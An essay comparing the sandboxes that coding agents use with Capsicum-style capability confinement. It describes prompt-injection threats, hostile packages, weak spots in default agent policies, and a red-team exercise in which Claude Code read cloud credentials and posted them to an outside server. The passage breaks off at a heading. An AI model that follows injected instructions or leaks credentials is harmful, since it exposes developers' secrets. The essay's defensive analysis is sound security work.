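# Operating-system sandboxes for coding agents compared with capability confinement

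## What a coding agent's sandbox has to do, and what capabilities are

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read a software project, edit files, and run builds and tests until it has finished a task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI can all do this on the developer's own machine. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program to limit which files it can touch and which other machines it can contact. Vendors build their agents' sandboxes largely from parts that macOS and Linux already supply. Operating-system researchers have worked since the 1960s on another approach, in which a program can use only what someone has explicitly given it. Each thing the program is given is called a capability.

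### From model output to a running command

A language model produces only text. On its own, it "can only propose shell commands", as OpenAI puts it, and another program has to run them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex does this. The agent sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, including a shell tool that takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the agent runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

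Without a sandbox, a process that the agent starts runs under the developer's account and can read, change or delete whatever the developer can. Unix file permissions don't prevent this, because their designers meant them to protect the users of a shared machine from each other. Capsicum Linux's *An Overview of Capsicum* (2015) points out that on a machine with one user, the bigger problem is protecting that user from their own programs.

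Anthropic names prompt injection and model error as two causes of unintended actions by agents. Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool output that an agent takes as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the problem may never be completely cured. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text before it, with no such separation. David C advises putting fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* lists a leaked codebase, a backdoor in the code and the deletion of every file on a computer as possible damage.

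A coding agent can do damage by mistake, without any attacker. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of cases in which the GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most occurred with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to redefine HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the real folder by mistake. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records the investor Matt Shumer's report of losing most of the files in a Mac home directory during a clean-up task. OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. That is probably right, but a sandbox that allowed writes only inside the project would have protected everything outside it.

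A hostile package is a third cause, and it need not influence the model. Suppose the developer asks the agent to run the project's tests, and the tests load a library whose author has hidden malicious code in it. That code has the same access as the command that loaded it. Reading the command beforehand would not reveal the hidden code, because the command's text is unchanged. This is the best reason for a boundary around the running process, because the boundary holds, in Anthropic's words, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Sometimes opening a project is enough. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, through which a malicious folder could run code with the user's access.

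The sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. According to Anthropic, a compromised agent with unrestricted network access could send out SSH keys, the secret files that let a developer log in to other machines. Anthropic adds that if file access were unrestricted, the agent could tamper with files to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

### The test job

Suppose a developer, Ana, asks an agent to run the tests for a project in /home/ana/app (the "test job"). The agent fetches the packages the tests need from one registry, a public server that distributes libraries. Ana's machine also holds an SSH key, a shell startup file (a script that runs whenever she opens a terminal) and a second private repository, payroll.

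The job needs only to read and write in the project folder, read the installed compilers and system libraries, and connect to the registry. If the command can read the key or payroll, a hostile package can try to send them elsewhere. If it can write to the startup file, the package can leave instructions that run in Ana's own terminal after the sandboxed command has ended.

### Ambient authority, lists and handles

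Without a sandbox, the test command has all of Ana's access, although nobody gave it any. Access that a program has merely because of whose account it runs under is called ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper's example is the Unix call open(). A program passes it a path but no credential, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, allows or refuses the call based on the account the program runs under.

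The kernel checks each request against an access-control list, a record kept with each file of who may do what to it. Unix permission bits are a short form of this list. A sandbox adds further rules, either as an allow list, which permits only what it names, or as a deny list, which permits everything except what it names. If Ana later copies a third repository onto the machine, an allow list that names only the project blocks access to the new folder, while a deny list that names only the SSH key permits it. A sandbox can use both kinds of list. By default, Anthropic's applies an allow list to writes and a deny list to reads.

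A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a software blog, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. The closest equivalent on an ordinary Unix machine is the file descriptor, a small integer that refers to an open file, directory or connection. When a program opens a file, the kernel keeps the record of the open file in its own memory and returns a descriptor, which the program uses to read or write. The program cannot gain access to a file by making up a number, but it can pass a descriptor to another process, which may then use the file without learning its path.

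Descriptors are still not quite capabilities, partly because they grant too much access. Watson, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Capsicum* that a program can change a file's permissions even with a read-only descriptor. More seriously, an ordinary process can keep calling open(), so the descriptors it holds don't limit its access. Capsicum, an extension of the FreeBSD operating system, blocks that call.

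Linux has a different feature that is also called capabilities. It splits the powers of root, the administrator account, into a fixed set of flags. One of them, CAP_CHOWN, lets a process change the owner of any file on the system. Such a flag cannot be limited to /home/ana/app, and any flags a process keeps are still ambient authority. The CAP_ prefix doesn't distinguish the two kinds of capability, because Capsicum also uses it to name rights on individual descriptors, such as CAP_READ.

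### Hardy's compiler

The standard argument for capabilities comes from an incident that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing file, BILL. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user specified BILL. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

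The compiler was a deputy, a program that acts with authority from more than one source. It had its own licence to write the statistics and the user's permission to write the debugging output, but it could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program led into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds them all inadequate. The compiler could not refuse every output file in SYSX, because some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. By then the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

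With capabilities, the compiler would hold a handle to the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. The compiler would use the handle meant for each purpose and would not look up files by name. A user without access to BILL would have no handle to that file to pass, so they could not make the compiler write there by supplying its name.

A coding agent is a deputy too. It has the developer's authority, and it reads text from strangers. David C considers language models "inherently confusable", which limits what Hardy's remedy can do. Programmers could write the compiler to use each handle for its purpose, but nobody can promise that a model will do so, because it may take any paragraph for an order. If Ana's agent holds handles to both app and payroll, injected text may still lead it to copy one into the other. Capabilities can, however, ensure that a command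 started for the test job never holds the payroll handle.

### Why lists and capabilities are not equivalent

Many textbooks have treated the choice between the two as bookkeeping. Draw a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each resource, and enter the permitted access in the cells. For the test job, part of it looks like this:

| Subject | app | SSH key | Startup file | payroll |
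|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's account | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| The test command | read, write | none | none | none |

An access-control list is a column of this table and a list of capabilities is a row. Miller and colleagues argue that the two are not equivalent, because the table is a snapshot that leaves out how programs refer to things and how the entries change. They call the belief that the two are equivalent the Equivalence Myth.

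An access-control list is kept with a file and names the subjects that may use it. Programs therefore need a separate way to refer to the file, usually a shared system of names such as paths. Any program can supply a path, whether or not it has any right to the file. A capability refers to the file directly, so a program cannot name the file this way without also having the right to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property, which Hardy's compiler lacked, "no designation without authority" and hold that no access-control list can have it.

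Lists also have to identify their subjects, which is hard when subjects come and go every second. Real systems use user accounts instead, which leaves no place to record the second row of Ana's table. In 2003 Miller and colleagues knew of no list-based system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. This part of their case has weakened, because an agent's sandbox does attach its rules to one command and the processes that command starts. The argument about names is as strong as before, because a sandboxed command still asks for a path and the kernel still consults rules about paths.

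Miller and colleagues answer two objections to capabilities, that they spread without control and that nobody can take them back. On the first, they argue that a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach, so a group of programs with no connection to the rest of the system cannot acquire new access from it. To keep the ability to revoke access, an owner gives other programs a capability for an intermediary that forwards requests, and can later stop the forwarding. This depends on every interaction being a message that an intermediary can forward, which is true of a pure capability system but only partly true of Unix.

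### Two senses of confinement

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who passes data to an untrusted service. Lampson regarded keeping the service away from the customer's other data as a largely solved problem. The confinement problem, in its strict sense, is to stop the service from leaking the data it was properly given. The service could leak that data through a file or message, the amount on the bill, or its effect on the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert because nobody intended it to carry information.

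Total isolation would solve the problem, but a program that can't call anything, even the operating system, is of little use. Lampson's more practical rule is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. Covert channels need further measures, such as slowing the program down. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner judged in 1975 that closing them would require unreasonable sacrifices.

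The useful sense of confinement for coding agents is a weaker one, in which a program can read and change only what someone has allowed it to. Capability confinement means running a program so that it can affect only what its capabilities let it reach. The test job could not meet the strict standard anyway, because it talks to a registry, and a hostile package could encode the project's source code in its requests. The weaker standard still protects the SSH key and payroll, because a command that can't read them can't leak them.

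### Five questions

Any scheme for confining the test job, whether it uses lists or capabilities, has to answer the following.

1. What can the command reach before anyone grants anything? This is the ambient authority that the scheme leaves in place.
2. Is knowing a name enough to use the thing? In Hardy's story it was. A command that comes across the path to payroll, in a log file for instance, should gain nothing by it.
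3. How small and how brief can a grant be? It might cover one file or a whole home folder, and it might end with the command or last until somebody edits the settings.
4. What happens to files and hosts that appear after the rules are written? Allow lists and deny lists give opposite answers.
5. Which programs outside act on the command's behalf? Lampson's rule about called programs applies here, and so does Hardy's story. The program that fetches packages for the command is one candidate, and an editor that later opens the project is another.

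With no sandbox, the test job does badly on all five. The command starts with access to everything Ana's account can reach, including the key, the startup file and payroll, and it needs only a path to use any of them. Nobody can grant it less than the whole account. It can immediately reach any repository Ana adds later, and the next terminal Ana opens will run whatever the command has written into the startup file.

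## Capsicum on FreeBSD: access only through handles already held

Capsicum lets a program discard its ambient authority. The program opens the files and connections it needs and then makes one system call. From then on it can use only the descriptors it already holds and any that another process sends it. Robert Watson and Jonathan Anderson of the University of Cambridge developed Capsicum with Ben Laurie and Kris Kennaway of Google, and presented it in 2010. According to the blogger Voss, FreeBSD 9.0 included it as an experiment, and the default kernel has included it since version 10.0 in 2014.

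Before Capsicum, capabilities were found mostly in research systems such as EROS. Watson and colleagues wanted to add them to a Unix that people already used, so they left the ordinary system calls in place, and a FreeBSD program runs as it always did until it turns on confinement. Capsicum is therefore fair to compare with the agents' sandboxes, because both confine much the same programs on the same kind of system.

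### Capability mode

A process enters capability mode by calling cap_enter, which needs no administrator rights. The kernel then sets a flag on the process that no later call can clear. Any child process it starts afterwards is in capability mode "from inception", according to the FreeBSD manual page *CAP_ENTER(2)*.

In this mode the kernel refuses access to global namespaces, the sets of names that every process on the machine shares. (A Linux namespace is something else, a private view of such a set.) Watson and colleagues list eleven of them on FreeBSD. These five matter most for the test job:

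| Names | What an ordinary process can do with them | What a process in capability mode uses |
|---|---|---|
| File paths | Open any file its account may open | A descriptor for the file, or for a directory above it |
| Process IDs | Stop or inspect the user's other programs | A descriptor for a process it started itself |
| Network addresses | Connect to any machine | An open connection, or a helper program |
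| Names of shared memory | Attach to memory that other programs use | Unnamed memory, which it shares by passing a descriptor |
| System settings (sysctl) | List network connections, among much else | A short allow list of settings |

The last row shows that Capsicum is a hybrid. System settings have no descriptors, so the developers had to create an allow list by marking the harmless ones. In 2010 they permitted about 30 of 3,000 settings. FreeBSD's *CAPSICUM(4)*, dated January 2026, gives the figure as about 60 of more than 15,000. Any setting added in a future release will be inaccessible to sandboxed processes until a developer marks it.

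Dozens of system calls accept a path, and if each needed its own check, it would be easy to forget one. Watson and colleagues put the check in the one kernel function that resolves paths for all of them. This placement catches cases that a list of forbidden calls might miss. For example, fexecve looks safe because it runs a program from a descriptor, but the program's file usually contains the path of a second file that the kernel must open first.

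### Rights that can only shrink

Ordinary Unix descriptors allow too much, so closing off names is not enough. Capsicum also attaches a set of rights to each descriptor, chosen from about 60. A program might hold a descriptor that lets it write to its log file but not read it, or one that lets it read a file but not change the file's permissions.

A program can remove rights from a descriptor but never add any. When the program uses the descriptor, the kernel compares its rights with those the operation needs and returns the error ENOTCAPABLE if one is missing. Again the check is in a single function, which turns a descriptor's number into the kernel's record of the open file. Watson and colleagues changed that function so that every caller had to state the rights it needed, and any kernel code they had overlooked would fail to compile.

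The rights belong to the descriptor, not the file. Capsicum Linux points out that two descriptors can refer to the same open file with different rights, so a program can keep full access for itself and send a weaker descriptor to a helper. A descriptor has all rights until a program restricts it, so a careless programmer gets a weak sandbox without warning. Ordinary Unix permission checks still apply, so if Ana's account may not write to a file, no Capsicum right will let her program do so.

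### Opening files beneath a directory

A test run may open thousands of files, and no launcher could open them all in advance. Capsicum allows a process to hold a descriptor for a directory and open what lies beneath it with openat, a call that takes a directory descriptor and a relative path. A program confined to Ana's project would behave like this:

```c
int app = open("/home/ana/app", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
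cap_enter();

openat(app, "tests/run.c", O_RDONLY);        /* succeeds */
openat(app, "tests/../main.c", O_RDONLY);    /* succeeds: stays in app */
openat(app, "../payroll/pay.csv", O_RDONLY); /* fails: ENOTCAPABLE */
open("/home/ana/.profile", O_RDONLY);        /* fails: ECAPMODE */
```

The process gets ECAPMODE when capability mode forbids the call altogether, and ENOTCAPABLE when it lacks the authority for this particular use of the call. The rules in FreeBSD's *OPEN(2)* also cover symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path. The process can't use a link inside app to reach payroll, because the kernel applies the same test to the link's target.

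The second openat line would have failed in 2010. The original Capsicum refused every path containing "..", the parent directory, even if the path never left the permitted tree. Watson and colleagues had found that a simpler rule, which stopped ".." only at the top directory, was unsafe when confined processes could move directories during a lookup. They judged cleverer rules riskier and accepted the loss of flexibility. The FreeBSD developer kib relaxed the ban in 2016 in *Allow some dotdot lookups in capability mode*. The kernel now records the directories it passes through during a lookup and accepts ".." only if it leads back to one of them. The feature was off at first, pending more checks, and *Enable lookup_cap_dotdot and lookup_cap_dotdot_nonlocal* later switched it on by default. Path lookup is still delicate code in a capability system because the kernel has to interpret strings,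 although only within a directory the process has been given.

A file opened this way inherits the rights of the directory descriptor. That descriptor must carry every right that any file beneath the directory will need, so a process that can write to one file in app can write to all of them. A separate program could open each file and pass the process a descriptor with fewer rights, but Capsicum Linux warns that this adds a lot of complexity.

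### Children, sockets and Casper

A child process inherits its parent's descriptors along with capability mode. This is convenient but somewhat dangerous, because the child also inherits any descriptors the parent forgot to close and the contents of the parent's memory, which may include a password. FreeBSD's manual advises executing the confined program from a descriptor, which replaces the inherited memory. The original Capsicum came with a library that did this and closed every descriptor not on a list.

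Process IDs are global names, so Capsicum offers a descriptor for a child process instead. The parent uses it to monitor the child, and the kernel terminates the child when the parent closes the descriptor.

A sandboxed program can also receive access later, when a program outside the sandbox opens a file and sends its descriptor over a local socket connecting the two. Watson and colleagues found this most useful with windowing systems. In an arrangement called a powerbox, the dialogue for choosing a file runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Choosing a file grants the sandboxed program access to that file only.

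Some operations are hard to do through descriptors. To look up a host name, the C library reads a configuration file and contacts a server, and capability mode blocks both. FreeBSD provides Casper, a group of helper programs, for such operations. A program opens a channel to a Casper service before it enters capability mode and sends requests over the channel afterwards. FreeBSD's *LIBCASPER(3)* lists services for name lookup, network connections, files named on the command line, user and group records, system settings and logging. According to the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, Casper runs the services in sandboxes, so a fault in one shouldn't spread to the others.

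In the BSDCan talk *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum*, Freeland (2025) demonstrates these techniques on a background program that passes messages between other processes and a device. The program can open the device and its socket before calling cap_enter. But it must also send signals to processes and write to shared memory whose names it learns only later, so it needs a Casper-style helper for those tasks. If part of a program still can't work inside the sandbox, Freeland suggests leaving that part outside and moving only the dangerous code into a confined child process.

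Freeland criticises other systems for what he calls privilege silos. On OpenBSD, for instance, a program restricts itself to certain groups of system calls, so one that needs a single call has to take the whole group. He concedes that Casper has a similar fault, because a channel opened for one purpose gives access to everything the service offers. This matters for the test job because, according to FreeBSD's *cap_net.3*, the network service is unrestricted by default. The programmer has to limit the channel, and Freeland shows one limited to looking up a single host on a single port.

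Such a limit is an allow list of names. The service is a deputy in Hardy's sense, since it uses its own network access on behalf of a program that has none. It is safer than Hardy's compiler because each request arrives on a channel that carries its own limits, so the service applies the requesting program's authority.

### Four programs

Watson and colleagues adapted four existing programs to find out how much work Capsicum takes.

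Tcpdump captures network packets and prints them as text, and its packet-reading code had a long record of security holes. It suits Capsicum well because it opens the capture device at the start and then loops. Two added lines put it into capability mode before the loop, but its remaining descriptors still let it read key presses from the user's terminal. *Introducing Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) gives the complete change as eight lines. Host-name lookup also stopped working, because the library opens its configuration file only at the first lookup. The team fixed this by switching to a resolver that sends lookups to a local helper. If such a small change can break a feature in a program this simple, larger programs will have more problems like this.

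Dhclient obtains a network address for the machine and starts with administrator rights. OpenBSD's developers had already split it into a privileged part and a restricted one, and two more lines of code cut off the restricted part's access to global names. That part still held a network socket, the file of address leases and a connection to the system log, so an attacker who took it over could have written false log entries or altered the leases. Capability mode stops a process from opening new resources by global name, but somebody still has to review the handles it already holds.

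Gzip, which compresses files, had no internal division. The team kept the main program, which opens the files, outside the sandbox and moved the compression code into a confined process that receives one descriptor to read and one to write. This took 409 lines, about 16% of the program's size. At first the new version ran faster than the old one, which puzzled the team. They had failed to pass the user's chosen compression level to the new process, a mistake the compiler could not catch, so it was using the wrong algorithm.

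Adapting Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, to Capsicum took two days and about 100 lines of code, out of 4.3 million. Its developers had already moved the code that draws web pages into separate processes designed to run without opening files themselves. Watson and colleagues say that such a small change would have been impossible without this earlier work.

Chromium needed a quarter as many new lines of code as gzip to use Capsicum, although it is a much larger program. The amount of new code depends on whether a program already separates the code that opens files and other resources from the code that handles untrusted data. Compilers and package managers mostly mix the two.

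### Chromium under six mechanisms

Chromium's developers and others had confined the same page-drawing processes in five other ways on Windows, Linux and macOS, so Watson and colleagues could make an unusually direct comparison. They counted the lines of sandbox code or policy in each and looked for gaps in the confinement.

| System and mechanism | Lines | Gaps they found |
|---|---|---|
| Windows access-control lists | 22,350 | USB sticks in FAT format and network connections unprotected |
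| Linux chroot (a restricted root directory) | 605 | Network and some shared memory open; needs a helper with full system privilege |
| macOS Seatbelt | 560 | Broad rights; shared memory all or nothing |
| Linux SELinux (administrator-set labels) | 200 | Can read all of /etc and the terminal; all sandboxes share one label |
| Linux seccomp | 11,301 | Can read any file through a forwarding thread |
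| FreeBSD Capsicum | 100 | None in file, network or inter-process access |

The Capsicum result is impressive, but the comparison favors it. The team compared its own prototype with code that other people had written under different constraints. The line counts also measure different things. Most of the Windows code forwards permitted requests to a trusted process, while the FreeBSD version could reuse a structure built for the earlier ports. Some gaps came from Chromium's choices rather than from limits of the mechanism. The 2010 version of seccomp blocked opening files completely, and Chromium's own code made it possible again. Linux has since gained a programmable version of seccomp, so the table is poor evidence about the sandboxes that agents use now.

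The argument for putting the policy in the program itself has held up better. With Seatbelt or SELinux, the policy is in a separate file. It falls out of date as the program changes, and whoever maintains it tends to loosen it so that nothing breaks. Chromium's code and its SELinux policy came from different organisations. Under Capsicum, the program's own code specifies what to open and what to pass on, so there is no separate policy to update. Keeping a separate policy accurate is even harder for an agent's vendor, which writes it before knowing which commands the agent will run.

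Watson and colleagues acknowledge that, because Capsicum has no policy file, an auditor must study the program to learn what it may do, instead of reading a short policy or analysing it automatically. They regard Capsicum and policy-based sandboxing as complementary.

### Speed

Capsicum adds little overhead. On a server with 1.86 GHz Intel Xeon processors, entering capability mode took 1.2 microseconds. Most older Unix sandboxes make two calls, chroot and a change of user, which together took about twice as long. Each use of a restricted descriptor added about 0.06 microseconds, which slowed a one-byte read by 9% and a 10,000-byte read by 4%.

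Starting a new confined process takes longer. Creating one, exchanging a message with it and ending it took 1.5 milliseconds, against 0.8 for starting an ordinary program. That difference would add 0.7 seconds to a test run that started a thousand programs this way. Confinement added a fixed 2.4 milliseconds to each run of gzip, and *A Taste of Capsicum*, a shorter version of the study, puts the overhead at under 5% for files of 512 kilobytes. All these figures are from 2010 hardware, and I/O-heavy builds may behave differently, but delays this small would not put off a developer who already waits minutes for tests.

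### Why a shell, compiler or package manager fails

If Ana's agent simply called cap_enter and then tried to start a shell to run the tests, the shell would not start. The usual call for running a program takes a path, and capability mode blocks that call.

If the agent opens the shell's file beforehand and runs it from the descriptor, the kernel still refuses, because the file gives the location of the run-time linker as a path. The linker is a small program that loads the shared libraries most programs need, on FreeBSD as on Linux. FreeBSD's developers solved this part by letting the agent run the linker directly and pass it the shell, along with descriptors for the library directories.

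The shell fails as soon as it has to find a command, because it searches a list of directory paths. If it did find the compiler, the compiler would try to open source files, headers and temporary files by path. A package manager would do the same, and would also try to look up the registry's address and connect to it. None of these programs is written to use the descriptor it holds for app, so opening a file by path fails even when the file is inside the permitted directory.

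These failures are safe because no access leaks, but they make capability mode useless as a wrapper around existing commands. A programmer has to change each program, or at least the libraries it uses to open things. FreeBSD's tracing tool, ktrace, records each operation capability mode would refuse. Freeland calls its output almost always a decent starting point, but the programmer still has to make the changes by hand. Watson and colleagues call this programming difficulty the biggest problem with Capsicum and similar designs.

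Capsicum is harder to apply to a coding agent than to tcpdump, because tcpdump's maintainers can adapt one program whose needs they know, while an agent runs whatever tools a project uses. Watson and colleagues mention a possible workaround, a shell named Plash that keeps its ordinary access, opens the files each command needs and runs the command in a sandbox. They thought it could handle simple pipelines with almost no changes to the programs, but would be awkward for commands that open more files as they run. SHILL and WASI are later attempts to run ordinary programs under capabilities.

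### The test job under Capsicum

If Ana had a test runner, a compiler and a package client written for Capsicum, a small launcher would run the test job as follows.

1. The launcher starts with Ana's ordinary access. It opens /home/ana/app and limits the descriptor to finding, reading, writing, creating and deleting files.
2. It opens the directories that hold the compilers and system libraries, and limits those descriptors to finding, reading and running files.
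3. It opens a channel to Casper's network service and limits the channel to the registry.
4. It creates a child process, which enters capability mode, closes every other descriptor and starts the test runner with clean memory.
5. The test runner fetches the packages and runs the tests. Any compiler it starts is in capability mode too, and gets only descriptors that the test runner passes on.
6. When the tests finish, or Ana interrupts them, the launcher closes the child's process descriptor and the kernel ends the child.

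Suppose one of the packages is hostile. Its code runs inside the test runner and can do whatever the test runner can. If it tries to open Ana's SSH key, the kernel refuses. If it finds the full path of payroll in a log file, it can't use that path, because payroll is outside app. It can't reach the startup file either. But it can read and alter everything in app, and it can send what it reads to the registry.

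The command starts with only processor time, memory, access to a few dozen system settings and anything the launcher forgot to close. It can use a resource by name only beneath a directory the launcher has granted or through a Casper channel. A grant can be as small as permission to read one file, and it lasts no longer than the process. Capsicum has no system call for revoking a descriptor that another process already holds, so the launcher has to end the process to withdraw access, unless it routed that access through a helper from the start.

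The command won't have access to a repository that Ana creates next week, even if nobody updates a rule, but it will immediately have access to a secret she saves inside app. Capsicum does less well on the last question, because Ana's editor may later run a script that the tests have changed, and Capsicum has no effect on the editor. The launcher and the Casper service, which act for the command, are small enough to review.

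### What Capsicum leaves open

Capsicum controls which objects a process can use and how, but does not inspect the data. *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* gives the example of a compromised word processor, which may be able to corrupt its output files but should not be able to search the user's home directory for private keys. A coding agent's output is source code that people and machines will later run, so damage confined to the output can still be serious.

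Capsicum also does not limit how much processor time or memory a process uses. According to Capsicum Linux, hostile code can keep the processor busy and allocate any amount of memory, because neither resource has a descriptor. In a pure capability system, a program would need capabilities for these as well. The confined process also shares the processor with programs outside the sandbox, so the covert channels that Lampson described remain possible.

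Capsicum's confinement depends on the kernel working correctly. In 2024 the security firm Synacktiv spent 40 working days examining the kernel code that a process can reach from capability mode. Pronchery, Sowerby and colleagues (2024), in *Security Audit of the Capsicum and bhyve Subsystems*, report that Capsicum seemed "generally well-written and mature", but that one critical memory error in the kernel would have let a confined process escape. FreeBSD's developers fixed it that September, along with a serious flaw in the library that Casper uses for its messages. The FreeBSD Foundation (2024) counted 27 problems, most of them in FreeBSD's virtual machine software and five under Capsicum. Every sandbox that relies on the host's kernel runs this risk. Capability mode reduces it somewhat by disabling many system calls, though that was not its main purpose.

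### Coding agents and Capsicum

People who run coding agents on FreeBSD seem to look first to jails, an older feature that gives a group of processes its own file tree and network identity. wal.sh's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents with FreeBSD Jails* describes a two-machine setup costing under $400. The operator works on one machine, each agent has its own jail on the other, and connections run in one direction only. The user who started the FreeBSD forum thread *on running coding agents in freebsd specially inside jails* was also interested in jails, but had failed to install Claude Code because the Node.js software it needed would not install. Jails are a sensible choice because a shell inside one can open files by path as usual, so nobody has to rewrite it. The software library *ai-sandbox 0.1.8* defines Capsicum settings for AI tools, with levels named "Basic" and "Strict", but such settings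 can't make an unmodified compiler work in capability mode.

Capabilities have had more influence on the agent program, which decides whether to carry out the tool calls that the model proposes. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, in which a capability is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of effect and φ is a true-or-false test on the call's arguments. The agent program holds a set of these pairs and allows a call only if one of them matches the call's effect type and its test returns true. The model never holds a capability, so injected text can't make it hand one over.

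Despite the title, φ is a test on strings. For a file, it might check that the path lies below a given folder. For a shell command, it splits the text into parts and checks them. This makes a CapScope capability closer to an entry in an allow list than to a descriptor, which refers to an open file regardless of the file's name. In the test job, CapScope can approve the command that runs the tests, but it cannot observe what a hostile package does once they are running. The design leaves such effects to an operating-system sandbox beneath it.

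*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) is closer to Capsicum in how it handles files. The agent writes programs in a restricted language where a token stands for a directory. A program can narrow the token to a single file below that directory, and the system rejects any result outside the directory, much as the kernel does with openat. *Lingering Authority* (2026), which cites Capsicum, proposes giving coding agents capabilities that, unlike Capsicum's descriptors, can be withdrawn.

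## What Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI allow by default

A coding agent has to run shells, compilers and package managers that nobody has adapted to Capsicum, so its vendor confines them with a written policy that states what a command may read, write and contact. An operating-system mechanism, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, enforces the policy. If the policy lets every command read Ana's SSH key, the key is exposed even when the mechanism works perfectly.

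### From prompts to sandboxes

Claude Code originally let the agent read files and asked the user before each write, shell command or network connection. Users tired of this within weeks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that they approved about 93% of the prompts, and that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Cursor let users list commands that could run without a prompt. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, which announced the sandbox in version 2.0, says that broad entries such as `zsh`, or even the seemingly harmless `find`, gave agents more access than the company wanted. Both companies adopted sandboxes so that agents could run commands without asking.

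Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (February 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These figures measure convenience rather than containment, since a sandbox that permitted everything would remove even more prompts. Fewer prompts might improve security indirectly if developers read the remaining ones more carefully, but neither company's figure measures that effect.

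### The default policies

The table below gives the defaults for shell commands on the developer's own machine. The Codex column follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and related pages from mid-2026. The other columns follow Anthropic's documentation and Cursor's *Run Modes* from autumn 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes | Yes, for commands that can work inside it |
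| What can a command read? | The whole computer, except certain denied directories | The whole disk | The whole disk, except files the user has told Cursor to ignore |
| What can it write? | The working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user adds | The working directory and temporary directories | The working directory and temporary directories |
| What can it contact? | No host until the user, a rule or a classifier approves it | Nothing | Nearly 100 built-in domains and any the user adds |
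| What if the sandbox cannot start? | Commands run without it | Codex refuses commands whose policy it cannot enforce | Commands that do not use the sandbox go to a classifier |

All three products allow writes only to listed locations and allow reads almost everywhere. They block network access or allow it host by host. Zed, a code editor with its own agent, also blocks network requests and writes outside the project by default.

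Codex recommends these defaults only for folders under version control, presumably because a developer can easily undo unwanted edits there. For other folders, it recommends a read-only mode.

Cursor's default network mode adds a built-in list of allowed hosts, and Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* gives "deny" as the default for hosts that match no rule. The list mostly contains package registries and programming-language sites, but it also includes github.com and every subdomain of googleapis.com. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can give a command a way to send data out.

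*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that Gemini CLI's policy files set readable paths, writable paths and reachable hosts separately for planning, default and edit-accepting modes. Before each command, Gemini CLI also removes environment variables that look like credentials, such as those with TOKEN or SECRET in their names. This deny list does not protect Ana's SSH key, because the key is stored in a file.

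The products also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start. Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required Linux package is missing or the user is on native Windows, unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`, which makes it exit. Codex has a bundled helper for Linux machines without bubblewrap and warns the user at startup. Refusing to run is the better default, because someone who turns on a sandbox will assume it is working.

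### Open reading

The default policies of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex are weakest at restricting what commands can read. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, and Anthropic states that commands can read credential files by default. Cursor's default read setting always lets commands read ~/.ssh, the usual folder for SSH keys. On Linux, Codex gives commands a read-only view of the whole file system, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

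Open reading is convenient because builds fail without compilers, libraries and certificates that are scattered across the disk. It is defensible only while commands can't send out what they read. When Anthropic announced the sandbox in October 2025, it said that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys". Commands can read those keys by default, so the claim depends entirely on the network restrictions.

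In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials and post the contents to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that the only defenses that work here are in the environment, namely network controls that block the upload and file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach, but the default policies don't include those file boundaries.

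### Stricter read settings

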